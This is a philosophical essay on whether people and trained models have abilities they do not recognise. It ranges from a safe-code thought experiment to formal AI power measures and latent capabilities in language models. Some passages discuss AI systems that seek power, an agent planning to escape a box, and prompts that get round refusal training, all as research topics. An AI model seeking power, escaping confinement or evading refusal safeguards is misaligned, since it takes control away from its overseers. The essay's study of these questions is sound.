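The man in the unlocked room is certain to get out if he turns the handle, but he is very unlikely to turn it, so it matters which probability we use. If a low probability of trying reduced people's freedom, someone who would never consider emigrating would be less free to emigrate than her restless neighbor. We should therefore ask how likely a person is to succeed if he tries to get the result. By that standard, Cara's chance of opening the safe is close to 1, far above Ben's. Dan's chance depends on whether he would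 find the safe in time.

Matthew Kramer, another theorist of negative freedom, also uses probabilities. Garnett reports that Kramer counts the consequences of a possible act, weighted by their likelihood, provided that "we can confidently assign probabilities" to them. Here "we" means the people measuring the freedom. An observer who has tested the door can be confident that the man would get out by turning the handle, whatever the man believes. On this approach, the observer's ignorance, not the agent's, limits what counts.

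### Winning a war without knowing it

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy called Ender commands fleets in what he believes is a computer simulator, against opponents controlled by his teacher, Mazer. After he wins the final battle, Mazer tells him that it was real and that he has won the war.

Ender exercised his ability to win real battles without knowing it, while Cara has an ability she isn't exercising. If a child handed her a toy keypad and she idly typed 170492, she would arguably be using the same memory that could let her open the safe, and she might still think she had forgotten the code. The philosopher Alan Millar would disagree, because he holds that a person exercises an ability only by doing the very thing it is an ability to do.

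Ender's victory is hard to reconcile with the recognition answer. He won through skill, so he must have been able to win, although he didn't know that he could affect a real war from the simulator. His case is also a problem for Garnett's simple rule. If Ender had tried to win the real war, he would presumably have left the simulator and asked for a ship, so the rule implies that he wasn't at liberty to win the war even while he was winning it.

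The difficulty is that Ender wins the exercise and the battle by the same act. Carter treats the freedom to press the right digits and the freedom to open the lock as one freedom under two descriptions, and could say the same about Ender. Garnett counts them as two freedoms, because a person can have one without the other. For example, a footballer at a training session is free to score a penalty but not to win a match. Ender could likewise win an exercise without winning a battle before anyone connected the simulator to a fleet, but not afterwards.

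It is less clear that Ender had power over the enemy, if power means being able to get what he might want. If he had wanted to spare them, he wouldn't have known he could do it by losing a game. His commanders knew what the simulator was connected to, and they used his skill to get what they wanted. So an ability that an agent doesn't recognize can add to the power of someone else who does. Similarly, a thief who knew what the panel was could tell Dan it was a thermostat and ask him to reset it by typing the owner's number.

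### The many and the few

Around 1550, the French author Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* how one man can hold down a whole country. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and everything else he uses against his subjects comes from them. La Boétie concluded that the tyrant will fall if they stop serving him, so they don't need to attack him.

In part of La Boétie's explanation for the subjects' obedience, they are in a position like Dan's. He says people who have grown up under a tyrant think obedience is natural, just as people born during a long polar night wouldn't miss the sun. But he also describes people who still love freedom and achieve nothing, however many of them there are, because they don't know about one another.

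David Hume, in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), likewise observed that force is always on the side of the governed. He concluded that rulers depend on opinion, and that people obey because they think government benefits them or that these particular rulers have a right to govern. Subjects who obey for those reasons may know their strength, so they are more like Mill than like Cara. Hume added that a tyrant's bodily force doesn't reach far, so the rest of his power must depend on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

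People's expectations of one another can keep them obedient even when they all know how strong they are. Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants to get rid of its governor, whose guards can hold the square against any crowd smaller than 3,000. Everyone knows these numbers. Each person will march if she expects the crowd to be big enough, and will otherwise stay at home to avoid being shot. If they all expect the others to march, they march and the governor flees, but if they all expect the others to stay at home, he remains in office.

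In both cases, everyone's expectation turns out to be correct. The town's problem therefore differs from Cara's. She falsely believes that she can't open the safe, and a single attempt would correct her. The townspeople each believe that the others will stay at home, which is true because they all believe it. A person who tested this belief by marching alone would only confirm it and might be shot.

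The townspeople need a signal, such as a bell that everyone hears and knows that everyone else can hear. Telling them how strong they are wouldn't help, because they already know. Telling them that everyone else wants the governor gone might not be enough either, since each of them would still have to expect the others to come out today. Finn and Gail, by contrast, only had to put together what they knew about the code. A governor who understood this would gain much more by banning meetings and taking down the bell than by hiding the size of his guard.

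Whether the town has the power to remove him depends on what we hold fixed. Its people could remove him through some combination of actions open to them, so they have the causal ability as a group. But they all want him gone already, and he is still there. By Goldman's condition, the town therefore lacks the power until its people can coordinate, even though none of them is mistaken about its strength.

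It is also unclear what it would mean for the town to know its own strength. Suppose each of the 10,000 people knows that 3,000 could take the square, but thinks nobody else does. They all stay at home, just as they would if nobody knew the town's strength.

### Blame for a power nobody noticed

Suppose the safe contains the antidote to a poison that a child has swallowed. Cara believes she has forgotten the code, so she doesn't touch the keypad, and the child dies. She knew that leaving the safe shut would be terrible, but she didn't know she had an alternative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists awareness of alternatives among the kinds of awareness that may be required for blame.

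We may blame Cara partly for not trying, regardless of her hidden ability. She had nothing to lose by trying, and with a child's life at stake even a tiny chance was worth taking. We would also blame Ben if he stood at the keypad and refused to guess, although his guess would almost certainly have been wrong. So we can blame people for not trying without deciding whether they had the power to succeed. To find out whether we also blame Cara for not *saving* the child, we have to look at why she didn't know she could.

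Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, contrasts innocent ignorance with ignorance that a person should have avoided. A grandfather who gives his granddaughter peanut butter isn't to blame for her allergic reaction if nobody has told him about her allergy. A paramedic who fails a patient because she can't work a defibrillator is to blame, because she should have learned how in her training. If she didn't study, her blame for failing the patient derives from her failure to study.

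Montminy also discusses Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car when she goes to collect her children from school. She gets talking to other parents, forgets about the dog, and later finds it unconscious. She was free to go back to the car at any time. On one view, we can blame her because she was capable of remembering the dog but didn't. On another, we can blame her only if she forgot because she didn't care enough about the dog.

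On both views, Cara has an excuse if her doctor convinced her that the memory was gone and she would have given anything to save the child. If she gave up because the child meant little to her, we can blame her on both views, provided she could otherwise have realized it was worth trying the code. If she cared deeply but overlooked an obvious reason to think she still knew the code, such as having typed it correctly the day before, we can blame her for this on the first view but not on the second.

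Other philosophers would excuse Cara more often. Neil Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that a person is to blame for wrongdoing only if it traces back to an act she consciously believed was wrong when she did it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Cara would then be to blame only if, for example, she had earlier refused to check whether she still knew the code while thinking that she ought to. Levy and Zimmerman think people rarely do what they consciously believe is wrong, so their view would excuse much of what we now blame people for.

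The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan are just as doubtful about blaming people for what they fail to notice. Greenberg quotes their challenge to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!" He replies that a person can catch a ball deliberately without deliberately exercising every ability involved. Similarly, Cara might be able to save the child deliberately even if she couldn't realize at will that she might still know the code.

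These disagreements affect what we can infer about power from blame. It seems unfair to blame someone for failing to do what she could not have done. So if we blame Cara directly for leaving the safe shut, we assume that she could have opened it then, even though she didn't know she could. If we blame her only because of an earlier fault, we need to assume only that she could have avoided that fault. Cases of culpable ignorance therefore support the idea of unrecognized power only if some of the blame is direct. Innocent ignorance isn't evidence against the idea, because ignorance can excuse a person without taking away the power, as in Ben's case.

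The townspeople are harder to blame individually. Someone who stays at home because she correctly expects everyone else to do the same hasn't overlooked any power of her own. The person who looks after the town's bell may have overlooked one, because she could bring everyone into the square by ringing it. If that has never occurred to her, she may be as innocent as the tennis player with the hidden racket. She has much less excuse if her neighbors have been hinting at it for weeks and she hasn't been listening.

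## How should a measure of power count plans the agent could not find?

If Cara tried to open the safe, she would almost certainly succeed, but if she merely wanted it open, she would probably go home. Anyone measuring her power has to decide which of these facts to use. AI safety researchers have proposed several formulas for an agent's power, partly because they worry that AI systems could gain too much power and that people could lose theirs.

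*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known formula. It defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measures it by how well the agent would do on average if it always acted optimally.

### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is, and so represents a goal. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state. The formula is

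POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- R is a reward function, and E is the average over a range of reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.
- V(R, s, γ) is the *optimal value*, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows the best of all policies for R.

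V includes R(s), the reward for the present state. The agent can no longer affect that reward, so the formula subtracts it. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the state it finally settles in matters. If it can settle in only one state, its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. If it can choose between two, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

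An agent's measured power depends heavily on which goals we count. If we counted only goals that reward being in a dead end, the agent would be most powerful there. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

### A night at the safe

If Ben is then left alone with the safe for eight hours, he has time to try 2,880 codes, because the keypad pauses after each wrong code and each try takes ten seconds. There are 1,000,000 codes, so his chance of opening the safe is about 0.3%. But the best policy for someone who wants the safe open is to press 170492 first, which works every time. The optimal value is therefore calculated as if Ben's chance were 100%.

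Suppose all that matters in the long run is whether the safe is open or shut. Ann can choose either, so her power is 2/3, and the formula gives Ben the same power. If we used his real chance p instead, his power would be 1/2 + p/6, because being able to choose adds 1/6 to the 1/2 that someone with no choice has. That comes to 0.5005, barely more than the power of someone who can't reach the keypad.

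The formula takes the environment as given, including the code, and then looks for the best policy. Ben has to choose a policy without knowing the code. We can represent this by treating the code as a hidden part of the state and changing the order of the steps:

- Find the best plan for each code, then average over the codes: 100%.
- Average each plan's success over the codes, then find the best plan: 0.288%.

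The example of Eva's coin involved the same difference between "every" and "some", but here the odds count as well. If Ben has seen the first five digits, his chance rises to 100%, since he can try the ten remaining codes in under two minutes. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for agents that can observe the whole state, and they leave hidden states to future work.

### Having the facts but not the answer

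Hiding the code doesn't help if Ben has all the facts he needs, as he did when the owner's note gave the code as the smaller prime factor of a twelve-digit number. The best plan is again to press the right digits first, so his chance comes out at 100%, even if he can't factor the number. (Chess causes the same problem for logics of ability.)

What Ben can do with the note depends on his tools. With a phone, he could factor the number in a moment. With only a printed list of primes, he could limit his guesses to the six-digit ones. There are about 69,000 of those, so a night at the keypad would give him about a 4% chance of success.

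Daniel Filan raised a similar case when he interviewed Alexander Turner on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An agent that wanted to calculate as many digits of π as possible would need a lot of computers. But the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, so on a measure based on optimal policies, the computers would add nothing to its power. Turner thought this was partly because the models leave out an agent's reasoning about its own thinking. He agreed that optimality is a problem in other cases, and said you don't have the power to win the lottery just because you could buy the right ticket.

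Turner also described a preliminary result about games in which one player's gain is another's loss. If two people play badly, each has some policy that would beat the other's actual play, so both have the power to win. Their powers add up to more than there is to win, and the excess disappears only when each plays as well as possible against the other. Filan found it odd that everyone is powerful as long as everyone plays badly.

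### A dozen soldiers

Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, had discussed the problem in a short talk in June 2020. In his example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He said that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. Every optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue the goal, so your average optimal value would still be high. Nobody knows whether such twitches exist, but even if they do, you seem to have very little power.

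Turner's solution was to measure how well *you* could achieve many goals, given the way you think. We treat the agent as an algorithm that takes a goal and the agent's observations so far, and produces a policy. Power is how well these policies do, averaged over goals. The twitches no longer count because a human-level algorithm wouldn't come up with them, or in Turner's phrase, they aren't "cognitively accessible".

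Turner and colleagues put this idea into the formula in an appendix. They replace the optimal value for a goal R with the value of following pol(R), which is roughly the best policy the agent knows of for R. Their example is an agent with an astronomical number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first final state, one leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. An agent that explores at random will soon find both states on the left and one on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two.

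With random rewards between 0 and 1, this agent's power at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random. Although the environment never changes, its power rises to 3/4 when it can choose among the three states it has found, and would be 5/6 if it could reach all five. Measured by optimal value, the agent has more power on the right than on the left (3/4 against 2/3). But if it knows of only one state on the right, it actually has more power on the left (2/3 against 1/2).

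This change alone doesn't give the right result for Ben. If he tries the codes in order from 000000, he will have reached 002879 by morning, so his chance of opening this safe is 0. If he always starts with his date of birth, his chance is 100%. To get 0.3%, we also have to average over the codes he can't rule out. A good measure therefore needs one correction for facts the agent lacks and another for plans it can't work out.

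### Which plans can an agent find?

Ben Pace, an audience member, asked Turner how to tell which plans an agent could find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history of observations, or making it stop searching after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer. The prime factor note suggests that such limits can work in simple cases, but that no single limit is right. Ben's chance of success with a phone is very different from his chance with a list of primes, so a figure for his power means little unless we also say how much time and which tools he has.

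Rob Miles asked about an agent that is shut in a box and thinks of a good plan for getting out. It would have more power outside, but if it already knows how to get there, doesn't it have that power now? Turner agreed that this is a big issue for definitions based on optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect its power to rise, because it has already taken its future opportunities into account. To the agent, its power seems to rise only when something surprises it, such as someone letting it out of a box it thought was too hard to escape.

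This reply suggests that the agent gains power when it finds the plan, before it moves. That fits the verdict on Eva, who knew how to win before she lifted the cup. Optimal value can't reflect this gain, because it is calculated as if the agent had the plan from the beginning.

Filan objected that many trained systems don't seem to take a goal as an input. A program that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its network, but it isn't obvious how to replace that goal with another. Turner agreed that this would be a serious worry for anyone applying the measure to a real system, but he still thought the picture was useful for understanding what people mean by power. The measure is easier to apply to people, who can take on a new goal when someone asks them to. There is no definite answer to how well the Atari program would do at another goal until we specify how to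 give it that goal.

### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares situations without giving them numbers. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with their probabilities, and each strategy open to an agent produces one. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives "wider" three meanings:

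- *Inclusion:* the larger set contains every lottery in the smaller set, and others too.
- *Interiority:* the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Extra money might do this by improving the agent's chances at whatever it wanted.
- *Permuted inclusion:* the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes relabeled. A choice between tea and coffee then gives as much power as a choice between red and white wine.

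An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a set that is larger in the first sense, and almost certain to choose one that is larger in the second. If a set is larger in the third sense, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the smaller set, but not always more likely. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two relations seldom rank the options, and Tarsney proves that no relation of this kind can rank every pair of situations.

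Suppose the probabilities reflect what each person knows. With one attempt, Ben can give the safe any chance of opening from zero to one in a million, while Ann can give it any chance from zero to certainty. She therefore has more power by inclusion. If someone offers to tell Ben the code, his set grows to match hers, because he can now plan to press whatever digits he hears. Tarsney points out that free information can never shrink the set, since the agent can always ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility.

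As with Braham's game forms, the result depends on how we describe the situation. If we write the actual code into the decision tree, hearing the code does not increase the agent's measured power.

Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as another way of getting information, because it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has. Learning to factor large numbers would then increase Ben's power, just as hearing the code would. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealization. The approach also assumes that the agent can pick the best strategy in the tree, though finding that strategy may be too hard for a real agent.

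### Influence the agent can see

*Empowerment* is an older measure that involves a different kind of knowledge. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action and S is the later sensor reading. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits the reading gives about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. If each action has a fixed result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

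In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) say that empowerment essentially counts the options "available and visible to the organism". *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is. Moving the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment because the robot can't perceive the effect.

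But seeing what an action has done is different from knowing beforehand which action will do it. Ben would see the safe open if he entered the right code. So if we take the code as fixed and count only what he can see of the door, he has two possible observations, open or closed, and 1 bit of empowerment. Ann also has 1 bit. If she entered the code from another city and never learned what happened, her empowerment over the safe would be 0, even though she knows how to open it.

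Ben's ignorance does lower what *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* calls general empowerment, a version that uses each action's average effect over all states of the world. With one attempt and every code equally likely, his empowerment falls to about half a millionth of a bit. Salge and colleagues also distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which may be wrong if its model of the world is poor, and Cara's estimate would be too low.

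Empowerment also includes influence that nobody would want. If the keypad had a screen that showed the digits as Ben typed them, he could produce a million different readings, and his empowerment would rise from 1 bit to about 20, even though he would be no better at opening the safe.

### Building in the agent's limits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to protect and increase people's power, so they need a measure that reflects what people can really do. They start with a model of how a person would behave given each possible goal, including the mistakes she would make. Her power in state s is then

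I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum is over all possible goals g. C(s, g) is the probability that she would reach g if she pursued it, reduced if it would take a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. This makes one reliable option worth more than several unreliable ones. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits of power.

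If we ignore delays and count only the goals of having the safe open and having it shut, Ann has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Ben has log₂(1 + 0.00288²), or about 0.00001 bits. The measures give these results for their night at the safe:

| Measure | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The same, averaging over codes the person can't rule out | 0.667 | 0.5005 |
| Empowerment, with the code fixed and only the door visible | 1 bit | 1 bit |
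| Individual power, from Heitzig and Potham | 1 bit | 0.00001 bits |

The choice of measure would matter to an AI system whose job was to increase Ben's power. If it used average optimal value, it would gain nothing by telling him the code, because by that measure he would already have as much power as Ann. On the last measure, telling him the code would increase his power by almost one bit.

An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes the person's behavior in more detail. She sometimes acts out of habit. Otherwise she tends to choose actions that seem better to her, and a number β measures how reliably she does so. Suppose a robot gives her k buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. If she never acts out of habit, she presses the right button with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). With β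 = 3 and ζ = 2, she has 1.8 bits of power with 5 buttons, 2.4 with 19 and only 1.5 with 100. Someone who never made mistakes would have 6.6 bits with 100 buttons.

Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of buttons is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 here. Extra options can therefore reduce a person's power. This can't happen in Tarsney's framework, because the agent can always ignore options it doesn't need.

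Heitzig and Potham also tested their measure in a small simulation, in which a robot learned to increase a person's power without knowing her goal. In all five runs, it fetched a key, unlocked a door she couldn't open and moved out of her way. But the locked door held her back rather than ignorance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the measure would work for someone like Ben.

The results are only as accurate as the model of the person. Heitzig and Potham warn that an inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. Cara has nearly 1 bit of power if the model predicts that she would try the code if she wanted the safe open, but almost none if it predicts that she would go home. In the second case, the measure misses an ability that she might use with a little encouragement.

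### When the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how this kind of measure is related to empowerment. They connect the two through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If she reliably gets whichever of several things she wants, the observer can tell which one she wanted. And if the observer can tell, her actions must be making a difference. In symbols,

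B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

where B is a lower limit that rises with her individual power.

None of this holds in reverse. In the miswired elevator, John can get to either the basement or the first floor, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. An observer who knows about the wiring can tell where he wanted to go from where he ends up. But he always ends up on the wrong floor, so his power to get where he wants is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee that people get what they want. They also compared the measures in randomly generated environments. The scores were correlated, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

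Average optimal value still sets an upper limit on an agent's power, much as ability that counts lucky guesses does in the logics of ability. If the limit is high, we also need to know which plans the agent could find. Turner told AXRP that an agent won't seek power if it doesn't know how to bring about the outcomes that would give it power. That is less reassuring about Ben than about the prisoner, because Ben could learn the code from Ann. Probably nobody could tell the prisoner which twitches are the right ones, even if they exist.

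## Does a trained model have a capability that nobody has brought out?

Somebody set the safe's code, and Ben can ask Ann for it because she knows it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and trains it to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Each adjustment makes the correct prediction slightly more likely. Being able to add helps a network predict the last line of a worked sum, so training may well produce that ability, but the process keeps no record of having done so.

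Engineers can learn what an ordinary program does by reading its source code, but they generally can't learn a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. They have to use *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show what it can do by prompting it, sampling many outputs, giving it tools or training it further. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible *prompts*, the texts a model receives, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts that are just 20 tokens long. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt. If the prompt was the problem, the model has a *latent capability*, something it could do with its present weights but doesn't do under ordinary prompting.

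A model does not have a capability just because some prompt would get it to do the task. Almost any model will produce a proof of a famous theorem if the prompt contains the proof and asks for a copy. A useful account of capability has to exclude that case but still count prompts that bring out something the model already had.

### What could count as trying

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with a version of the possibility analysis that they think most people who test models take for granted. On this version, a model can do something if it does so reliably under some conditions, such as a particular prompt. So a model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability.

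But this version also counts successes that don't come from the ability being tested. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Models can also score well because the test questions were in their training data. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

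Their solution adapts the conditional analysis of "can", on which a person can do what she would do if she tried. They propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds at the task when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, without assuming that models have intentions.

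To check whether a model is trying to add when asked "What is 23 + 34?", a tester can vary the question. The output should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that was told to output 57 will still do so when 23 becomes 24, which shows that it wasn't trying to add. The tester excludes such cases and measures how often the model succeeds in the rest.

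Separating trying from succeeding also helps explain how different kinds of elicitation work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a few solved examples in the prompt get a model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still get it to comply.

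Perfect refusal training would be a problem for Harding and Sharadin. If no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, the model would seem to have lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. Lehrer raised the same difficulty for people with his example of a man who has an aversion to red candy. Harding and Sharadin say they could borrow Mandelkern and colleagues' solution and require that some action leading to the result be available to the model. For a model that only writes text, they measure availability by how likely the model is to write something that counts as the action.

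Their test needs adjusting for models that choose each token partly at random. These models may give different answers to the same question, so a tester who rewords it has to compare how often each answer comes up. The account requires only that the right conditions exist, and neither the developer nor the model needs to know which prompt works. It is therefore close to the causal answer, with an added safeguard against accidental success.

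Requiring reliability also means that a single failure doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. One failure may come from an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading the answer.

### Five words

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed how much a prompt can affect a model's performance. A version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, got 17.7% of one set of arithmetic word problems right. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, it wrote out its working and got 78.7% right. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

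Extra words alone didn't help. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% on the first set, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%. The five words that did help contain no information about any of the problems, and the model's weights were the same throughout. So the model already had whatever it needed for the sums, apart from the suggestion to write out its working.

Still, the low score fairly measured how well the model does arithmetic without writing out its working. It misled only those who took it as a measure of arithmetic in general. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation internally, while a model that writes out its working can read its earlier lines and build on them. Similarly, many people can multiply two three-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

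Park and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, looked for the moment when a model acquires a capability. They trained small image generators on pictures of simple objects that varied in features such as size and color. They left out one combination, for example small blue objects, and tested during training whether the model could produce it. At a certain stage, well before ordinary prompts for the missing combination began to work, the researchers could get the right picture by changing the model's internal signals or by exaggerating the color in the prompt. The model had learned to combine the two features before it learned to respond to ordinary prompts for them.

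This resembles Cara's position in one respect, because she still has the code but the request "please open the safe" doesn't elicit it. However, a belief about herself stops her, and nothing in the experiment depends on the image generators having beliefs.

### Latent or absent

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. *Steering* means changing a network's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

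They first compared two prompts, one that asked only for the final answer and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The results on GSM8K include a striking reversal:

| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9.2% | 64.4% |
| gemma-2-2B | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| gemma-2-9B | 3.0% | 66.6% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. With the answer-only prompt, the larger gemma model did worse than the smaller one. With the other prompt, it scored five times as high. Someone who used only the answer-only prompt would have wrongly ranked the smaller model above the larger one.

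They then tried to get the same improvement without asking for steps. They recorded a model's internal signals on both prompts and computed the typical difference between the two sets. They converted this difference to fit a second model and added it to that model's signals while it answered the answer-only prompt. They didn't need correct answers to the questions they used for this. With the difference taken from a larger model in the same family, Qwen1.5-7B's score rose from 9.2% to 56.0%, and its outputs became longer. The small gemma model, which had gained little from the step-by-step prompt, rose only from 5.8% to 9.5%.

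Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering, like prompting, can bring out a dormant capability but can't create a missing one. This argument would be circular if the only sign that a capability was dormant were that steering brought it out, but they have some separate evidence. They compared each *base model*, which has had only general training, with a version that had also had *post-training*, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. If both do equally well with the step-by-step prompt, the base model probably had the capability already. The two versions did equally well in the Qwen1.5 family, where steering worked well. In the gemma-2 family, the post-trained versions did much better, and steering didn't close the gap.

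Their second experiment makes the boundary less clear. They took the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, both with 4 billion weights, and added it to a base model with 14 billion. The larger model's score on a set of mathematics exam questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its own post-trained version. All the models were already using step-by-step prompts, so prompting hadn't been enough to reach the higher score. But the method isn't dependable. In the same setting, a signal from the larger model lowered the smaller one's score from 52.3% to 49.5%.

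Before anyone tried steering, it would have seemed that the larger model could gain those ten extra points only through training. So calling a capability "absent" always means that no known method brings it out, and it can be reclassified as latent without any change in the weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions incomplete, partly because step-by-step reasoning was hard to bring out in one family of models while more advanced mathematics was easy to bring out in another.

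### One success in 256 attempts

A tester can also leave the prompt alone and ask the same question many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, 256 attempts include at least one success about 92% of the time. For a set of problems, researchers calculate this probability for each problem and take the average.

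Whether the model can solve such a problem depends partly on who or what picks out the successful attempt. Ben could open the safe with unlimited attempts because he would know he had succeeded when it opened. Success is also easy to recognize when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests or a proof that a computer can check. But if the model produces 256 pieces of advice for a patient and only two or three are good, someone else has to know which ones. Taking the most common answer doesn't help much when the right one comes up only 1% of the time.

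Pass@k can also give credit for guessing. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which researchers often use to test models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that picked answers at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. Given 1,024 attempts at each question, it would score about 64%. Harding and Sharadin use a similar example, a program that picks every token at random. With enough luck it could produce any text, and they think very few claims about its abilities are true.

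*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates these cases with two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a problem. Below the first, which is tiny, the problem is effectively out of reach. Above the second, which is much higher, the model can solve it reliably. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time typically falls in between. The paper does not count such lucky successes as reliable capability, but it treats these in-between problems as the frontier of what a model is learning.

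### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Pass@k became central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of output that led to right answers more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, asked whether models trained this way had learned to solve problems they could not solve before.

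They compared models before and after this training. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With many attempts, sometimes as many as 1,024, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Given enough attempts, the base models could also solve nearly every problem the trained models could solve.

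Suppose that a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 54%. But with 18 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems on average, because it can eventually solve nearly all of them while the trained model can't solve more than 60.

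Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly brings out reasoning that the base model could already produce. The steering experiments also suggest this. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that steered models began their answers with a much narrower range of words, as if steering had limited them to a few promising openings.

Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the trained model had no advantage when both models had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had also found.

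Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure because a base model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also sound, and by this standard reinforcement learning helped even with large numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this worry. They read correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of those problems. Their main result also held in programming, where it is very hard to pass the tests by guessing.

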